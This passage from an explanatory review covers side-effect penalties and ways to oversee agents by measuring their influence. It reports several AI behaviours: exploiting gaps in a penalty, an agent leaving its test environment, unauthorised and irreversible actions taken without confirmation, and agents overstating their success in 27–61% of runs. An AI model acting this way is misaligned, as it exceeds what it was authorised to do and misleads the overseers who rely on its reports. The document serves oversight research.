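Without a penalty, the robot takes the aisle and does 0.3 units of damage. A complete penalty would send it round by the yard, where it would do none. The encoder's incomplete penalty sends it through the chilled room, where it does 0.8 units. This is worse than having no penalty, even though the encoder's penalty measures damage to the boxes perfectly. An engineer who checked only the features that penalty uses would think it had worked, because the boxes stay upright.

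A more capable robot might find similar routes that the engineer has not thought of. Krakovna and colleagues expect more capable AI systems to be better at exploiting gaps in what their designers specify. The penalty also changes where the robot goes, so it may encounter situations that were rare in the encoder's training data.

Penalties based on lost options have another problem that better features alone would not fix. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that attainable utility and future tasks protect the agent's own options. If the storeroom's vaccines spoil, a clinic loses them, but the robot can still reach the charging point and deliver every crate, so the values of its auxiliary goals need not change. Turner and colleagues similarly note that an agent's auxiliary values may not reflect its effects on distant parts of the world. An engineer could add the goal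 of delivering usable vaccines, but the robot would then need features that show whether the vaccines are usable.

Penalising irreversible actions is also difficult when actions take a long time to undo. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises an earlier method for misjudging such actions, because it learns which actions are reversible from the order of events within a fixed window.

### Missed influence and false alarms

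A false alarm occurs when the penalty covers something the robot doesn't influence. If the model correctly predicts that the robot's action makes no difference to the clouds, keeping them among the features does little harm. It does more harm if the model has wrongly learned that, for example, shutting the loading door causes rain. The penalty would then discourage the robot from shutting the door, and the rain would soak the stock.

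Too many false alarms can also stop the robot from working. In SafeLife, the agent stopped moving when Turner and colleagues made the penalty strong enough. Even an accurate penalty can cause a similar problem. When Ni and colleagues applied one from the start of training, 16 of 20 runs ended with a success rate below 10%. In these runs, the robot typically picked up the object, collected a bonus for doing so, and ended the episode a few steps later. Training first without the penalty and adding it later avoided this.

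Missed influence is still the more serious error for an impact penalty. A robot that refuses to shut a door or stands idle draws attention, and an engineer can look for the false entry and correct it. But a robot that warms the chilled room keeps delivering boxes and earning a high reward, so neither its work nor its penalty reveals the problem. Training also gives the robot an incentive to take any route that earns more reward and does damage the features omit, but no incentive to seek out false alarms, which lower its reward.

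For the warehouse, this favours using more features than an encoder trained for controllability would supply. The engineer could add thermometer readings for the chilled room and the storeroom even if the log shows no sign that the robot affects them. The comparison with doing nothing would then remove changes that the robot did not cause. Extra features would make the penalty harder to learn, as the larger encoders did in SafeLife, so the engineer would have to choose ones that could reveal harm.

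## Using learned influence to oversee agents

An engineer who chooses extra thermometers for a robot's penalty is doing part of an overseer's job, which is to find out what the robot can affect and decide what to watch. A learned account of the robot's influence would help with this if it met four requirements. It should be complete, because nobody will check an effect it omits. People should be able to read it. It should be current, since a new password can suddenly extend the robot's influence. It should also show how uncertain it is, so that people can distinguish a valve the robot has never touched from one that does nothing.

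### From a readable map to 128 unnamed numbers

AC-State, the method of Lamb and colleagues, comes closest to being readable, because an engineer can draw each of its codes as a dot and each action as an arrow between dots. This map fits on a page for a robot arm with nine positions, but it would not for a warehouse, where ten doors alone have 1,024 combinations of open and shut. A causal graph needs only one dot per door. But causal dynamics learning, which learns such a graph, needs someone to name the variables first, and it missed 39% of the real causal links in its robot arm test.

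Methods that learn from complex images mostly return vectors. The controllable part of a CF-JEPA encoding, for example, is 128 unnamed numbers. An engineer can train a probe to read the chilled room's temperature from them, but only with measured temperatures to train on. The engineer must also already suspect that the temperature matters, so probing won't reveal effects that nobody has thought of.

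Few of these methods report how reliable their results are. AC-State's code for a place does not show whether the robot went there once or 1,000 times. The randomised test of Liu and colleagues guards against listing features that the agent does not affect, but a feature missing from the list may be unaffected or merely untested, and an overseer would want to know which.

### Estimating influence from transcripts

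Suppose the warehouse also uses a language-model agent to answer emails, book lorries and order supplies. The agent observes text, such as web pages, and acts by sending messages and making tool calls (requests for another program to do something). Nobody has to infer these actions from images, but their effects can still be hard to trace.

Song and colleagues estimate how much such an agent influences what it later observes, using only transcripts. Their method, EELMA, approximates a version of empowerment based on the actions the agent really takes:

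$$\mathcal{E} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{P(o_* \mid o_t, a_t)}{P(o_* \mid o_t)}\right].$$

Here $o_t$ is the current observation, $a_t$ is the action, and $o_*$ is an observation from a randomly chosen later step, with near steps more likely than distant ones. Suppose the agent confirms and cancels a booking equally often, and a later page shows which it did. Knowing the action then raises the probability of that page from ½ to 1, which contributes $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit. If the agent's action has no effect on the booking, knowing the action doesn't change the probability, and the contribution is zero.

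Counting can't supply these probabilities, because the same page rarely occurs twice word for word. EELMA therefore turns texts into vectors and trains networks $\phi$ and $\psi$ to give the real later observation a higher score than observations from other transcripts. One score uses the current observation and the action, and another uses the observation alone. The estimate is the average difference:

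$$\hat{\mathcal{E}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\phi(o_t, a_t)^\top \psi(o_*) - \phi(o_t)^\top \psi(o_*)\right].$$

Each score approximates the log-probability of $o_*$ given that score's inputs, minus the log of $o_*$'s overall frequency. Subtracting one score from the other cancels the frequency term but may not cancel the scores' errors.

Song and colleagues tested estimates of an agent's influence in text versions of a grid world and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could calculate the true values. The rank correlation between the estimates and the true values was between 0.80 and 0.94. When they had a language model reword the descriptions, the estimates stayed accurate in the grid world, but in the puzzle the average estimate fell to 0.025 bits, against a true value of 0.295. An overseer using the puzzle estimates would have underestimated the agent's influence almost twelvefold because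 of the wording.

Another test used WebArena, a set of simulated websites. In three of its four domains, models with higher estimated influence earned more reward, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.94, though each correlation is based on only four models. The fourth domain, an online shop, showed no clear relationship. Across all 16 pairs of model and domain, the correlation was 0.39, which is the better guide for comparing agents that do different jobs. In a customer service test where every model nearly always failed, the smaller models had higher estimated influence because they made up invalid tool calls, and the method counted the varied error messages they received as influence.

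Two other results are more relevant to an overseer, whose main concern is not task success. On a copy of Reddit, one model had a fairly high estimate although it did its tasks badly. In 40% of its runs, it had left the test environment for outside pages, mostly on the real Reddit. The estimate was misleading as a measure of skill, but an overseer would want to look into that agent.

Song and colleagues also removed the automatic login from a shop's administration site, so the agent had to find the password itself. EELMA's estimate averaged 0.268 bits when the agent typed valid login details and −0.094 bits when it typed invalid ones. The true quantity can't be negative, so the second figure shows the size of error to expect, but the gap between the two was clear. EELMA could therefore point a reviewer to the steps in a long transcript where an agent gains access to something.

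This measure would still miss a good deal. Song and colleagues say it does not capture indirect influence on other agents' beliefs and decisions. If an email leads a supplier to cancel a delivery and the supplier doesn't reply, the transcript won't record the effect. An agent that deletes old orders every time it can will score zero for doing so, like the robot that always pushes. A choice between keeping and deleting a customer database carries at most one bit, like the button that cuts the power to a million houses.

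### Teaching an agent to explain changes

EELMA tells an overseer something about an agent. Training can instead give the agent itself a better grasp of its effects, which is the aim of EnvRL, a method that Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ENVRL*, built on the same two predictions as many world models. While the agent learns its task, it also trains as a forward model and an inverse model:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} - \lambda(t)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(o_{t+1} \mid o_t, a_t) + \log p(a_t \mid o_t, o_{t+1})\big].$$

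The language model that chooses the actions also makes both predictions. The weight $\lambda(t)$ falls to zero during training, because keeping it constant lowered the final success rate.

The tests used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The table gives success rates for two sizes of the model Qwen2.5, each trained with two reinforcement learning algorithms:

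| Model and algorithm | ALFWorld | ALFWorld with EnvRL | WebShop | WebShop with EnvRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO | 72.8% | 77.4% | 56.8% | 67.0% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, GiGPO | 86.7% | 91.8% | 67.4% | 74.2% |
| 7 billion parameters, GRPO | 77.6% | 80.4% | 66.1% | 68.6% |
| 7 billion parameters, GiGPO | 90.8% | 94.5% | 75.2% | 76.3% |

EnvRL improved performance in every comparison, although several of the larger model's gains are smaller than the variation between training runs. Removing the inverse part, which infers actions, lowered the smaller model's performance by 2.5 to 3.9 percentage points, so it accounts for some of the benefit.

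Wang and colleagues note that actions in ALFWorld are easy to infer because the observations partly reveal them. This is a known weakness of one-step inverse models. If a page reads "booking cancelled", the agent can name its action without representing the cancellation fee or the driver who has lost a day's work. The experiments measured how well and how efficiently the agents did their tasks. They show that learning about effects can make an agent more capable, but because they didn't measure side effects, they don't show whether it also makes the agent more careful.

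### Doing the job and something else besides

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures carefulness directly. Its benchmark, SABench, contains 201 office tasks involving emails, calendars and support tickets. In one task, the user asks the agent to reply to a client's complaint, and the system contains a linked ticket about the same problem. Four of the 11 models tested sent the reply but also commented on the ticket without being asked.

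The benchmark calls such changes collateral damage and defines them as a set:

$$CD(\tau) = W(\tau) \setminus (A_{\text{explicit}} \cup A_{\text{implicit}}).$$

$W(\tau)$ contains every change the agent successfully made during run $\tau$. $A_{\text{explicit}}$ contains the changes the user authorised, and $A_{\text{implicit}}$ adds only one more, marking an email as read while handling it. A run counts as a violation if $W(\tau)$ contains any change that is in neither set. The definition therefore measures whether the agent had permission, so a harmless unauthorised comment counts as much as a confidential email sent to the wrong person.

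Of 2,211 runs, 15.2% contained a violation. The rate was 38.8% on ambiguous tasks and 8.4% on the others. One ambiguous task is to forward "Alice's email" when Alice has sent two with the same subject. On ambiguous tasks the user has authorised nothing yet, so any change the model makes before asking a clarifying question is a violation. Every model had instructions to ask in such cases.

| Model | Goal reached | Runs with a violation | Violations on ambiguous tasks |
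|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.6% | 5.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.1% | 7.5% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 13.4% | 31.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.6% | 23.9% | 62.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 90.5% | 25.9% | 60.0% |

The highest violation rate is 4.7 times the lowest, although the models reached their goals about equally often. Comparing GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 by task success alone would show almost no difference.

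Among runs that reached the goal, 12.8% contained a violation, but this figure is inflated because ambiguous tasks have no goal to miss, so every run on them counts as a success. Without those tasks the figure was 4.1%, a fairer estimate of how often an agent that finishes the job also makes an unauthorised change. Which changes are permitted is also partly a matter of opinion. Three people judged 106 possible changes without seeing the benchmark's labels. They reached a clear majority on 78, and the majority agreed with the benchmark on 72 of those.

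Prompting agents to stop and ask before making risky changes reduced violations by 52% to 71% in three models, but it lowered task success by 13 to 17 percentage points.

### Knowing what a tool does

SABench does not test whether an agent understood what its extra comment would do. *Small agents should know what their tools do* instead labels each tool in its simulated world with the records it touches and whether it only calculates, reads data, makes a correctable change or does something irreversible. A program that needs no learned features then replays an agent's calls and checks, among other rules, that the user confirmed each irreversible action.

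Training on office tasks raised the success of Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, from 53% to 99%. On the same kinds of task, the untrained model had taken 94 irreversible actions without confirmation, and training removed them. The researchers then moved the trained models to an online shop with unfamiliar tools and counted unconfirmed payments, cancellations and refunds over 547 tasks:

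| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7 | 24 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1 | 45 |
| Phi-4-mini | 2 | 6 |
| Falcon3-3B | 2 | 39 |

The last three models completed at most 14% of the shop tasks before training, so they had few chances to spend money by mistake. Qwen3-4B is a better test because it already completed 74%. Training raised that to 83% but made the model less careful, probably because it had learned to ask before using particular office tools rather than before any action with irreversible effects. Adding the declared effects to the tool descriptions only reduced the number of unconfirmed actions from 24 to 19. None of these models has more than four billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

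### Ignorance and indifference

A robot might spoil the goods in a storeroom because its model doesn't represent their temperature. Another might predict the damage correctly but still leave the storeroom door open, because shutting it takes time and nobody penalises the loss. Better features can correct the first robot's mistake, but they would not change the second robot's objective, and might help it find plans that earn more reward while doing damage.

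One way to tell them apart is to give the agent the missing information and see whether it behaves differently. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (Zhang, 2026) used this kind of comparison. Agents could read records and then travel back in time once to change something, but whatever they had read stayed true. Reading the wrong record could therefore prevent them from changing the fact they needed to change. Four of the five models tested, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, read that record in a quarter to three quarters of episodes.

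Putting a reminder of the rule on every record prevented most of these mistakes, and notes naming what each record would lock worked no better. Only GPT-4o-mini did not improve with any of the help. So most of the models could work out the effect but often didn't do so unprompted. For agents like these, a learned list of effects might add little to a well-placed reminder.

The mistake also kept Zhang's agents from succeeding, so the test doesn't show how an agent would act if it gained from the damage. To test that, an overseer would need a situation in which the harmful action benefits the agent. If the agent predicts the harm when asked, but causes it just as often when it can see that prediction, the overseer has to change the agent's incentives or permissions.

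Asking the agent is not a reliable check by itself. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that agents may cause unintended side effects if they trust their own optimistic forecasts. Agents' reports after the fact can also be wrong. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026) added complications to tasks in simulated everyday apps, such as changing the password of a payment account. The complications included a conflicting request from one of the user's contacts and a tool that fails without explanation. Across 16 models, agents claimed more success than they had in 27.4% of runs without the complications and 61.4% of runs with them. Some of these claims may have been honest mistakes, but they would still mislead an overseer who believed them.

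### What logs and permissions already show

For a language-model agent, much of the information that other methods try to learn is already recorded. A log of tool calls shows which bookings the agent cancelled and which emails it sent. It doesn't always show whether a call worked, so Lia and Dipta also compare the databases before and after each run. In one of their complications, a tool returns the same error whether or not it has made the change, so only the database shows which happened.

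Unlike logs, permissions cover actions the agent has never tried. An agent without write access to the ticket system can't comment on a ticket, however it words the request. The list of permissions is also up to date as soon as an administrator changes it. But the agent could still email a colleague to ask them to add the comment.

An agent's permissions show which tools it may use, but reveal less about what those tools do. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets providers label a tool as read-only or as one that "performs irreversible actions" (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found no such labels on 58.8% of 2,766 tools from a random sample of servers. A larger census in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) found that only 12.9% of 98,291 tools had a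 meaningful label for whether their changes are destructive, though about half were marked read-only.

Labels can also be wrong, and *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) recommends isolating risky tools and requiring confirmation for consequential actions. Finding the risky tools automatically is difficult. Two people read 40 software repositories for *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) and identified 319 destructive tools. The study's automatic search had flagged 54 of them.

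Even a perfect set of labels describes only what happens inside the connected systems. Suppose the warehouse's agent emails a carrier to move a pickup to the next morning, and a pallet of vaccines spends the night on a warm loading dock. The log contains the email, and the agent had permission to send it, but neither the log nor the permissions contain any information about the vaccines. To test whether rescheduling has this effect, an overseer could put a thermometer on the dock and randomly choose between two pickup times for test pallets. Methods for learning influence can help detect such effects, using the log as an exact record of the agent's actions.
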